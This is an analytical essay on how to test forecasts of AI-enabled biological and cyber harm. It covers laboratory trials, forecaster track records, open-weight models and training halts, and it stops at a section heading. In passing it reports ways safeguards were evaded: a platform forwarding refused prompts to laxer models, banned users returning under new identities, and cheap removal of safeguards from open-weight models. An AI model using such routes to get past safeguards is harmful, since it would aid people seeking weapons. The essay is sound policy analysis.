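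Whether such a trial triggers action can depend on the measure chosen. In 2025, a company that had promised to act only on a significant rise in complete successes would have had no reason to act, while one that had promised to act on any progress through the steps might have acted on a small effect. Partial progress is the better leading indicator, because novices who get further now may finish with better models or more time. The company would still have to choose the measure and the size of the gain before the trial.

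The study's design could have hidden part of the danger. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, could not use it outside the sessions, and often used it less fully than they could have. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, even though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of an experiment. However, participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use might not have changed the result. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, above any single AI model.

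The work was also easier than an attack would be, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials and let people attempt the tasks separately without linking them into one project. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers writes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world. The organiser thinks the result shows that the risk in 2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from written tests, but would not rely on that result alone.

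### How the result changed estimates of an outbreak

The forecasters' median estimate of the likelihood of an outbreak fell from 0.3% to 0.2% in a second survey three months after the first. Of the 65 people who answered it, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them.

This response seems small given the surprise, but it may be reasonable because the outbreak question also covers laboratory accidents and attacks by states, which have little to do with novices. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the question is about 2028. Parry and colleagues found that the forecasters cut their estimates of novices' ability to make a live virus by much more than their estimates of an outbreak, as one would expect if they saw laboratory skill as only one of several obstacles.

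The trial result may not explain the whole revision, though. Forecasters also saw one another's predictions before answering the second survey, and their answers moved closer together. Someone who had said 1% might have lowered their estimate because the trial was reassuring or because most of the others had said less. Showing half of the forecasters only the trial result would help separate these two effects.

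The people who predicted the trial best started with slightly lower estimates of the chance of an outbreak. Parry and colleagues ranked everyone on twelve questions about the trial, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate for an outbreak fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. But the middle half of their initial estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, so people who were about equally good at predicting the trial disagreed about the outbreak by a factor of more than 70.

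The most unusual part of the survey was that it recorded in advance how forecasters would react to possible results. If a repeat in 2026 finds that 25% of novices succeed with AI and 5% without it, anyone can check whether the forecasters' median rises to 0.7%, as their recorded answers imply, and ask them why if it doesn't. The METR post calls the recorded predictions a very useful reference point. Without them, experts could have decided afterwards that they had expected the result.

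The recorded answers are not fully consistent. A consistent forecaster's present estimate cannot be lower than every estimate they give for the possible results of a repeat. Yet the median after the 2025 result was 0.2%, while the lowest median for the repeat was 0.3%, for a result in which 5% of the AI group succeeded. The medians may come from slightly different sets of people, and it is hard to be precise about risks this small. A company that wanted to tie safeguards to such a curve should still check each person's answers for this problem and ask them to correct it.

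### The wait for a repeat

Half of the forecasters' predictions for the AI group in a 2026 repeat were between 6% and 7.5%, and the median was 7%. In a group of 77, that range spans about one person. This close agreement doesn't make the prediction precise, because even if the true rate is exactly 7%, chance could easily produce two successes or nine. About eleven successes, or 14%, would cast serious doubt on the prediction, since a true rate of 7% would produce that many or more only about 2% of the time.

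Active Site has a new study of novices, but no results seem to be public yet. MATS's *Active Site*, a page for a research training programme, mentions a 2026 study that should yield chat logs, weekly notebook entries and measurements for each task. It does not give success rates or say whether the tasks have changed. The forecasters assumed that newer models would be tested with the same tasks, design and sample size. If the tasks have changed, someone will have to decide whether the old forecasts still apply, preferably before the results appear.

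There is already some reason to think 7% may be too low. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of participants' conversations with AI in the 2025 trial, which found that the models often gave wrong advice. The novices' lack of practical skill, which people can gain only by doing the work, was therefore not the only thing holding them back.

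Hong and colleagues noticed the same problem in the DNA assembly task, the only one where the AI group did slightly worse. Models frequently suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Better models can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, and they contrast a 2025 model that recommends the wrong DNA fragments with a 2026 model that recommends the right ones. Novices might not succeed more often as a result, because they would still have to carry out the work, and most people in both groups also failed to produce the virus. But a forecaster who expected almost no change because text cannot teach manual skill should reconsider how much of the failure came from a lack of manual skill.

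The METR post proposes running trials like the 2025 one about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. AI companies released four advanced models during that trial, and its results came out about six months after it ended. The trial cost $1.9 million, which the post describes as comparable to leading biology benchmarks, so finding people able to run it was a bigger obstacle than money.

### The 2022 tournament

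In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, which provides a larger sample of forecasting ability than a single trial. The institute announced that 38 of these questions had known answers by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews how the participants did.

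They were worst at predicting progress in AI. The table shows the average probabilities they had given to what then happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

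Both groups underestimated AI's test scores, superforecasters most of all. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters also expected the least practical help from AI, which made them the most accurate group. Their success in the trial does not prove that they have special insight into biology, and their failure on test scores is not a reason to ignore them.

The two errors also affect different parts of a harm forecast. FRI's participants expected AI to match top virologists on a written test years later than it did, and most of the trial's forecasters then expected too much from models of that kind in the laboratory. A company that relied on both sets of forecasts would have predicted too late a date for reaching its trigger and overestimated how much reaching it would change what beginners could do. These errors could partly cancel in an estimate of harm for a given year, so the estimate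 could be correct even though both forecasts were wrong.

By contrast, the participants overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. Perhaps forecasters underestimate progress in software and overestimate it where people must build or handle physical things. The laboratory trial fits that pattern, but a few cases chosen after the fact cannot establish it.

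Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change and extending the current trend. FRI explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, and there is weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule.

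Some of the resolved questions were about bioweapons, but FRI's review does not report accuracy on them separately. Two other questions in the tournament's biology section, on malaria deaths and mRNA vaccines, were due to resolve in 2024. Good forecasts of malaria deaths would show that someone understands public health statistics, but they would be weak evidence that the same person can estimate how many people want to start an epidemic.

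The tournament's most relevant forecasts run to 2050. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, the median superforecaster expected one attack by then in which a non-state group kills at least 1,000 people with a biological weapon, and the median biological risk expert expected two. No such attack is known to have happened before. If the expected attacks are spread evenly over 28 years, the forecasts imply about 0.14 and 0.29 attacks in the first four years. The chance of seeing none so far would then be 87% and 75% respectively, so the absence of attacks is only weak evidence against either forecast.

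The experts gave higher forecasts than the superforecasters for attacks of this kind in general, but lower ones for attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. For these larger attacks, the experts' median was zero and the superforecasters' was 0.038 by 2050, or about 0.14% a year. Only 14 people in the tournament counted as biological risk experts, so one or two of them could have shifted the experts' median.

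#### Does accuracy on short questions help?

FRI divided the participants into four groups by their accuracy on the 38 questions and compared the groups' estimates of various catastrophes by the end of the century. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Accuracy on the 38 questions therefore gives little basis for deciding whose views on long-term risk deserve more weight.

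FRI found that a good score on the 38 questions gives almost no help in choosing between an alarmed forecaster and a relaxed one. Similarly, the best predictors of the laboratory trial gave widely differing outbreak estimates. FRI's finding does not show that accuracy is irrelevant to long-term judgement. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most and least accurate of the main groups of participants, which left little difference in accuracy for their risk estimates to reflect. Many of the questions were also far removed from human extinction.

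A company choosing people to write its harm forecasts should therefore look for a record on similar questions, such as the results of earlier laboratory trials. Very few people have such a record yet. More questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, including one on how many international health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people, for which both groups predicted about two.

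### Older forecasts of mass-casualty attacks

People were giving probabilities for biological attacks long before anyone worried about chatbots. Three well-known forecasts have passed their deadlines.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey (2005) | Major biological attack anywhere in the world | 32.6% on average | Mid-2015 | None known |
| Graham-Talent commission (2008) | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction anywhere in the world | Over 50%, unless governments acted urgently | End of 2013 | No mass-casualty attack known, but the term is disputed |
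| Martin Rees (2003) | One million casualties from "bioterror or bioerror" in a single event | About 50% | Event starting by the end of 2020 | Depends on the origin of COVID-19 |

Richard Lugar, then chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, published *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* in June 2005. He had asked 85 specialists to estimate the chance of several kinds of attack. For a major biological attack, their answers averaged 19.7% over five years and 32.6% over ten. Nobody appears to have carried one out in that time. But if the ten-year figure was right, there was still a 67% chance of no attack. A sceptic who had said 5% would have given that outcome a 95% chance, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4 in the sceptic's favour.

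The experts surveyed also put the chance of a major chemical attack at roughly 30% over ten years. In August 2013, sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus during the Syrian civil war. Anyone scoring the forecast would have to decide whether the experts had this kind of attack in mind, since much of the concern at the time of the survey was about terrorists, and Western governments blamed the Syrian state for the attack.

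The Graham-Talent commission, which Congress had created to study how to prevent terrorists from using weapons of mass destruction, published *World at Risk* in December 2008. The commission judged it "more likely than not" that terrorists would use such a weapon somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. It also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

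No mass-casualty biological or nuclear attack followed. The forecast is still hard to score, partly because the commission did not define its terms precisely enough to settle small cases. In April 2013 somebody posted letters containing ricin to President Obama and a senator. That month two brothers bombed the Boston Marathon, and prosecutors charged the surviving brother with using a weapon of mass destruction, because American law applies the term to ordinary bombs. Neither event resembles what the commission warned about, but a determined defender of the forecast could cite either.

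The commission could also have defended its forecast by pointing to the words "unless the world acts" and saying that governments had listened and prevented the attack. That would have been difficult to argue, because in January 2010 the commission itself gave the US government an F for its efforts to improve the response to biological attacks. The commission closed soon afterwards, so by the deadline no official body remained to account for the forecast. If one reads the forecast as a 50% chance and a sceptic had said 5%, the five years without such an attack favour the sceptic by about 1.9 to 1. Multiplying this ratio by the Lugar survey's would be a mistake, because the two forecasts cover many of the same years and terrorist groups.

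Rees, a British astronomer, made his prediction as a public wager and described it in his book *Our Final Century* (2003). By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 through Long Bets, a website for long-term public wagers. For Rees to win, an event starting no later than 31 December 2020 had to cause one million casualties within six months.

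COVID-19 killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, enough to meet the casualty threshold in the wager between Rees and Pinker. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory. If it spread to people from animals outside a laboratory, the pandemic does not count and Pinker was right. Scientists have not settled the matter, and American intelligence agencies have reached different conclusions, several of them with low confidence. Although the wager had a clear deadline and a numerical threshold, nobody can say with confidence who won, because the result depends on a cause that investigators may never establish.

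For its question about pathogens that escape from laboratories, FRI's tournament would instead have a panel of experts estimate the chance that each deadly outbreak began with an escape. If they said 30%, the outbreak would count as 0.3 of an event. This rule makes it possible to score the forecast without waiting to be certain of an outbreak's cause, but the score then depends on who sits on the panel. The rule suits a forecast of an expected number of events better than a bet that one person must win.

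#### Did silence change anyone's mind?

There is little sign that the absence of attacks lowered the forecasts. Lugar's report put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at up to 50% over five years. After three and a half quiet years, the Graham-Talent forecast gave more than a 50% chance of an attack in the next five. The comparison is loose, because the two forecasts came from different people and did not cover exactly the same attacks. Lugar's specialists do not seem to have answered the same questions again, so nobody knows whether they changed their minds.

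Rees's case is clearer. In *On the Future* (2018), he recalled having put the chance at 50% and said he still hoped to lose the bet. Spread evenly over about eighteen years, that 50% leaves only about a 14% chance for the four years that remained when Pinker took the bet. Rees may simply have been honouring an old public offer, but a forecaster who revised his estimate each year would have had good reason to ask for better terms.

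COVID-19 may have influenced forecasts more than the quiet years before it. FRI's median expert gave a 0.3% chance per year to a kind of event that has already happened if the pandemic began in a laboratory. Forecasters who believe it did, rather than that it came from animals, would reasonably choose a higher number. The forecasters' wide disagreement about 2028 could therefore come partly from different beliefs about how the pandemic began.

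## If nothing happens, how could we tell a wrong threshold from a danger that was held back?

Suppose a company decides its model has met a biological threshold and adds safeguards, and then two years pass without an attack or any of the warning signs the company had listed. Critics say the threshold was too cautious, while the company says its safeguards worked. The lack of attacks and warning signs is consistent with both claims and at least four other explanations, but each also predicts something else that investigators could look for.

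| Explanation of the silence | What else it predicts |
|---|---|
| The threshold was too low | Novices do much better in laboratory trials with the model, and some people try to attack with unrestricted models, but they fail at steps where AI doesn't help |
| The model never truly met the threshold | Novices do no better with the model than without it, even when its safeguards are off |
| Safeguards worked | Protected models refuse would-be attackers, who move to unprotected ones, so the incidents that do occur involve unprotected models |
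| Few people wish to attack | Serious attempts stay rare even with unrestricted models, and violent groups use AI for bombs and guns instead |
| Attempts take years | Police find unfinished projects, and cases that surface later turn out to have begun soon after the trigger |
| Attempts were hidden or never linked to AI | Searches of old cases and seized computers reveal attempts, or uses of AI, that the original counts missed |

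Several of these may be true together, and two of them overlap, because harm won't rise at a threshold if almost nobody wants to attack. They are still worth separating, because if attackers try and fail at a particular step, a company can move its threshold to the ability that would get them past that step, whereas if nobody tries, no test of a model can show where the harm begins.

### What trials and blocked requests can show

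A laboratory trial can distinguish a threshold that was set too low from one the model never met. If novices succeed far more often with the model, it has the ability, but that doesn't explain why no harm followed. If they do no better with it, the company overestimated the model's ability from its test scores.

For models from mid-2025 the evidence favours the second reading, since novices with AI completed the core tasks of the Active Site trial no more often than those without it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a similar gap on a written test. Biology novices who took the Virology Capabilities Test with help from AI models scored 28%, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The novices may have used older models, but people also seem to get much less out of a model than it can do alone. A trigger based on the model's own score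 could therefore be met well before any user can act on the knowledge.

RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* is more alarming. It argues that AI models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons, and cites guidance from models on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. That claim is about the quality of the guidance, whereas the trial measured what beginners did with it. Both could be right if the people who benefit most already have some training. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued in an interview with Wiblin that the field has worried too much about novices and too little about mid-tier actors. If he is right, companies have attached the lower biological thresholds to the wrong group.

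To see whether safeguards worked, investigators need to know what happened to the people a model refused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological cases. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes one in which a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request had come through an intermediary platform that automatically sent prompts Claude rejected to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities. In another case, filters kept a bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher worked with weaker ones.

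If safeguards were having an effect, we would expect to see users go elsewhere after being refused. But one company's refusals do not stop an attack if another company's model answers the same question.

These cases also don't show that Anthropic stopped any attacks. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, the users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not assert that they intended harm. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, calls them examples of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. The safeguards hindered weapons programmes if Weber is right, or medical research if the scientists were working on vaccines. Either way, the cases provide little evidence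 about the untrained people whom the lower thresholds mainly concern.

Counting flagged efforts could also overstate how many attacks were prevented. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days, a pace of more than 400 a year. Righetti's rates imply only about five attempts a year worldwide to turn a virus into a weapon. A company that counted every flagged effort as a prevented attack would be claiming to have stopped some 80 times as many attempts as those rates imply.

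Slow or hidden attempts are harder to check for. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with its own laboratories, sprayed anthrax from the roof of an eight-storey building in Tokyo in 1993, but nobody became ill, as *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts. A similar failure today might leave nothing for a database to record, even if the attackers had used AI at every stage. The only remedy is to look again later and ask questions about AI use that the first investigators may not have asked.

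### Would attacks stay rare anyway?

Many people who work in biosecurity think biological attacks are rare because hardly anyone wants to use a biological weapon. For *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They pointed out that an attacker cannot aim a virus or control when it spreads, and cannot protect their own side without revealing the plan. For nearly any goal, a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack is cheaper and more predictable. AI makes those easier too, so it may not make biological weapons any more attractive than the alternatives. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001.

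Recent events give this view some support. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research that found Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude and other AI tools for combat operations and to design explosive devices. The militants had a motive for mass violence and access to AI, but the reported uses were conventional.

Two of Olvera's experts also estimated how many Americans have the resources to misuse a viral genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND arrived at 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, and up to three times as many if the private sector is included. Michael Montague, another biosecurity specialist, started with 400,000 to 700,000 people. He assumed that one in ten knows how to turn an assembled genome into a live virus, that one laboratory in ten has the right equipment, and that one person in 100 could work there unsupervised for the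 hundreds of days required. That leaves 40 to 70 people.

AI could plausibly remove the first of Montague's cuts by supplying the missing knowledge, but it would not provide the equipment or the privacy, so the total would be 400 to 700 people. At the rate Righetti assumes for biology PhDs, 0.3 attempts per million people a year, even 700 people would make about one attempt every 4,800 years. Sharkey's highest figure, 30,000 people, would mean about one every 110 years.

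*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) made a related argument two years earlier. Information is an early step in a chain that also requires materials, equipment and practice, so attacks might stay unlikely even if AI supplied all of the information. The paper's finding that AI gave little help is now out of date, because it came from studies of models such as GPT-4, but the argument about the chain does not depend on the model tested.

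People on the other side of this debate mostly agree that attackers are rare, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries about what happens when they no longer need rare skills. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes his warning that renting a powerful AI would give intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in 10 million wants to start an epidemic and one in 10,000 knows how. If the two are unrelated, a country of 300 million has 30 people with the motive, and the expected number with both the motive and the skill is 0.003. If AI gives the skill to one person in 100, that expected number rises a hundredfold to 0.3, even though no more people have the motive.

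So the rarity of motive does not by itself rebut Amodei's argument. He needs to show that AI can replace enough of the skill, and that attackers could also get the equipment and time that Montague thinks so few have. Olvera accepts that robotics and automated laboratories could lower the competence required, and that economic upheaval could make more people want to attack.

The historical record is too thin to settle the question. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that it is hard to say whether knowledge is the barrier to biological attacks, because there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in all of history. Transformer notes that the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year and that almost none of them attack anyone. This shows that skill is not sufficient. But on Righetti's figures, the world's 150,000 laboratory-trained PhDs would make only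 one attempt every 22 years, so the rarity of attacks by them is to be expected whether or not knowledge is the barrier.

Even the case of Aum Shinrikyo supports both sides. In 1995, two years after its anthrax attack failed, the cult released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people. It had switched to a more practical weapon, as Olvera's interviewees would expect. But it released the sarin by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips, and Transformer reports that a spray, as originally planned, could have killed hundreds or thousands. Better advice might have made Aum far deadlier, though it was only one group.

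The two views differ about what will happen to the few people who try. If the practitioners are right, those with unrestricted AI will still mostly choose other weapons, or get stuck for lack of equipment and privacy. If Amodei is right, the number of attempts may hardly change, but untrained people will get much further than before.

### Why the forecast needs branches

In September 2026, Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times that he and his colleagues anticipated a major AI scare in biology, and potentially a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident in the next year". He gave no probability or conditions. If neither happens in that time, he could say governments and companies heeded the warning, and a critic could say he was wrong.

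A harm forecast avoids this by giving one number for unmitigated risk and another for each set of safeguards that might be in place. In the table's invented example, a company and a critic each forecast how many serious attempts by untrained people, helped by a model past the threshold, investigators will find within two years.

| Conditions | Company expects | Critic expects | How far silence favours the critic |
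|---|---|---|---|
| No added safeguards | 6 | 0.5 | About 245 to 1 |
| The company's own safeguards | 1.5 | 0.4 | 3 to 1 |
| The company's safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 to 1 |

The company and the critic disagree most about a world without safeguards, which the company is trying to prevent. With safeguards in place, their forecasts are similar, so two years without the predicted harm provide little evidence for one over the other. A critic who treats those years as a refutation is using the 245 to 1 ratio from the top row, when actual conditions justify at most 3 to 1.

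If the company had recorded only the number six, with no conditions, it could claim success either way. After two quiet years, it could say that its safeguards had prevented all six attempts. If six attempts did occur, it could say that its forecast had been exactly right, even though it should have expected only 1.5 with its safeguards in place, and six would suggest that they had failed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts are 1.25% a year with no protections and 0.4% a year with the full package. Neither covers the situation a company is most likely to be in when it reaches a trigger, with only its own safeguards in place.

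Conditions can also change during the forecast period. Early in 2026, according to Transformer, nobody in the United States had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, a biosecurity news digest from Homeland Security News Wire, notes that the government had imposed new rules on such orders by November. If compulsory screening began halfway through the invented forecast, the company would expect half of 1.5 plus half of 0.5, or one attempt. If the forecast had no branch for screening, the company might credit its own filters with a fall caused by the new rules.

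### Open-weight models as a partial test

Since companies protect their own models, evidence about unmitigated risk has to come from elsewhere. The closest thing to an unprotected group is people who use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads the organisation's research on AI and biotechnology, explains that developers can't enforce safety controls once they release such a model. Her team found that removing the safeguards was trivial and cheap.

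If safeguards on closed models are preventing attacks, we would expect to see misuse of equally capable open-weight models. If there is none, the safeguards probably aren't the reason attacks haven't happened.

#### How far behind are they?

This comparison works only if open models are about as capable in biology as closed ones, and the evidence suggests that they are close. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk. Guerra's team also found that the open models it tested in 2026 were quite comparable to frontier models.

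The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026 by Reflection, which makes Beam, has the most detailed recent scores. Reflection gave 13 open-weight models the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions on practical work with pathogens that biosecurity experts consider potential weapons. Every model scored between 48.3% and 61%, well above the human experts' reference score of 31%. On the text-only part of the virology test, the best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%.

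That is within the range of 55% to 61% that Hindustan Times gave in May for the latest models, but those models may have answered a different version of the test. Reflection's comparison included no closed models. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured how far open models trail closed ones, but only on cyber tasks. In August SecureBio reported that an unreleased model had beaten every other model it had tested on the virology questions, so the best score can also change quickly. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 estimate, in months, of how far open models trail closed ones in biology.

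#### Has an open model met the trigger?

Often nobody has evaluated the models properly. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family had received all four kinds of evaluation the paper recommends, and most had received none.

A developer's choice of baseline can also hide that a model has crossed a threshold. Reflection rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning it does not materially expand the threats relative to comparable open-weight models. Yet Beam had the highest score of all 13 models on the pathogen test. If every developer compares its new model with those already available, each release can count as a small change, and none as the one that crossed the threshold. A forecast that starts when "an open model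 reaches the threshold" therefore needs to define the threshold as a fixed level of ability.

#### What the comparison leaves uncontrolled

People who use open models also leave less evidence. Anthropic found its biological cases because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that people can run open-weight models on their own hardware. If a company noticed half of the serious attempts involving its own model, and investigators discovered one in ten of those involving open models, equal counts would mean there were five times as many attempts with open models.

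We can use Righetti's rates (2.6 attempts a year without the AI capability, 5.2 with it) to roughly estimate how much evidence to expect. Suppose open models had the capability from August 2025 and investigators find one attempt in five. Over the following 15 months, they should find an average of 0.65 attempts if AI made no difference and 1.3 if it did. Finding none would favour "no difference" by about 1.9 to 1, which would raise an undecided person's confidence that AI made no difference from 50% to 66%.

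Even a long period without attacks by users of open models would not show that the threshold was wrong, because DNA screening protects against them too. If suppliers are turning attackers away, the danger may be real but held back by a safeguard that no AI company controls. Screening has gaps, though. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points out that some people can culture biological material themselves without buying DNA. An attack by one of them would be weak evidence about how well screening works.

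The number of would-be attackers is also outside anyone's control. If few people want to start an epidemic, there will be no attacks with either open or closed models, however capable the models are. The people who use open models may also differ from those who use closed ones. Someone planning an attack has a reason to choose a model that nobody monitors, which could make open models look more dangerous than equally capable closed models would be without safeguards. But Beam, with about 500 billion parameters, is far too large for an ordinary home computer, so an attacker without technical skill might settle for a smaller, weaker model.

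Incidents would be more informative than their absence. If investigators searched with equal care for serious attempts to cause harm using open models and equally capable closed ones, and found several with the open models but none with the closed ones, that would be good evidence that the danger was real and that the closed models' safeguards were holding it back.

### What a halt hides

Filters change what people can do with an existing model, whereas a halt in training prevents the next model from being built. Nobody can then observe whether that model would have caused harm, so neither the company nor its critics can prove whether the halt prevented any.

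If a company halts training, the part of its forecast that covers models already released can still be tested. Suppose a company's released model meets the trigger, and the company expects one serious attempt a year with that model and four a year with the stronger one it was about to train. It halts training but leaves the released model in use. It should then expect two attempts over the next two years, with about a 13.5% chance of seeing none. A critic who expected 0.2 attempts a year would have put the chance of seeing none at 67%, so two years without an attempt would favour the critic's forecast by about 5 to 1.

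But it does so only for the released model. Whether it also counts against the forecast of four attempts depends on why the company chose that number. If the company assumed that many people are already trying to attack and that each improvement lets a few more of them succeed, two years without an attempt would undermine that assumption for both models. If it instead expected the stronger model to do something entirely new, such as designing viruses that infect people, a weaker model's record would provide very little evidence about the forecast.

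This second kind of forecast is realistic. Guerra wrote in September 2026 that AI could not yet design viruses that infect humans. The AI-designed viruses that scientists had described in *Science* a month earlier infect bacteria, and making them took elite researchers with well-equipped laboratories. If the great danger starts at an ability that no released model has, years of experience with released models could be reassuring but irrelevant to that danger. A company should therefore record the reasons for each number before it stops.

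The more developers join a halt, the more protection it offers, but the harder it is to show later that it was necessary. If only one company halts, its competitors may release models as strong as the one it gave up. The results can then be used to test its forecast, but the halt will have prevented little of the harm. If every developer halts, there will be no stronger model anywhere to learn from.

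A halt does make some evidence easier to collect. The results of laboratory trials would apply to the best models in use, because developers would not have released better ones in the meantime. Attempts that take years would have time to come to light before the technology changed again. Researchers could also use harmless viruses in trials of a model that the company had trained but not released. People would still get better at using the released models, and the software around those models would still improve, but much more slowly than if a new model arrived every few months.

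People may use a lack of incidents to argue for ending the halt on training. Allowing training to resume after two years without incidents would mean treating the record of the released models as evidence about the stronger ones. It would be safer to base the decision on what novices and trained biologists can do with the strongest model already available, and on whether DNA screening and other protections have improved during the halt.

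## What does cybersecurity show, where incidents are frequent?

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024. With so many incidents, a forecast of extra cyberattacks could be tested within months, whereas a forecast of an epidemic might take centuries to test. OpenAI first applied its cyber thresholds in 2026, and several serious incidents followed that year, but some did not happen in the way the thresholds mainly described.

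### What the cyber thresholds claim

OpenAI has two levels for cybersecurity, as it does for biology.

| Level | What the model can do | Harm attached to it | First applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of software flaws | A greater volume of existing kinds of attack, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders | February 2026, to GPT-5.3-Codex |
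| Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Catastrophe, if a single actor hacks military or industrial systems or OpenAI itself | September 2026, to GPT-6 Astra |

As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as reaching the High level. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out the higher Critical level for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met that threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI later gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it released to a small group of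 vetted customers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High threshold for cyber capability. Its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. Two months later, OpenAI treated a model as High. As in biology, the company had correctly anticipated the capability but had not forecast how many attacks would follow.

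Anthropic's policy of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. An earlier version named destructive cyberattacks as a possible danger, but Anthropic said that neither the threshold nor the safeguards were clear yet, and it then dropped the category. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons, but no new cyber threshold.

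Anthropic still restricts its models. It first offered Claude Mythos only to selected organisations, and Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its generally available models block most cyber work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which these blocks stopped Claude Opus 5.5 at the first prompt in all 50 trials of simulated attacks. With the looser settings for approved testers, the model completed 34 of the 50. The test probably overstates the protection, because a determined attacker would disguise a request instead of giving up, but it shows that a company can have strong safeguards without a threshold that outsiders could check.

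The US government has also acted without a clear standard. When Anthropic released a related model, Fable, to the public, officials feared users could get around its safeguards. SecureBio recounts that the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and that Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. Nobody had recorded beforehand how much harm would justify a withdrawal, or what evidence would justify ending it.

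### From wording to dollars

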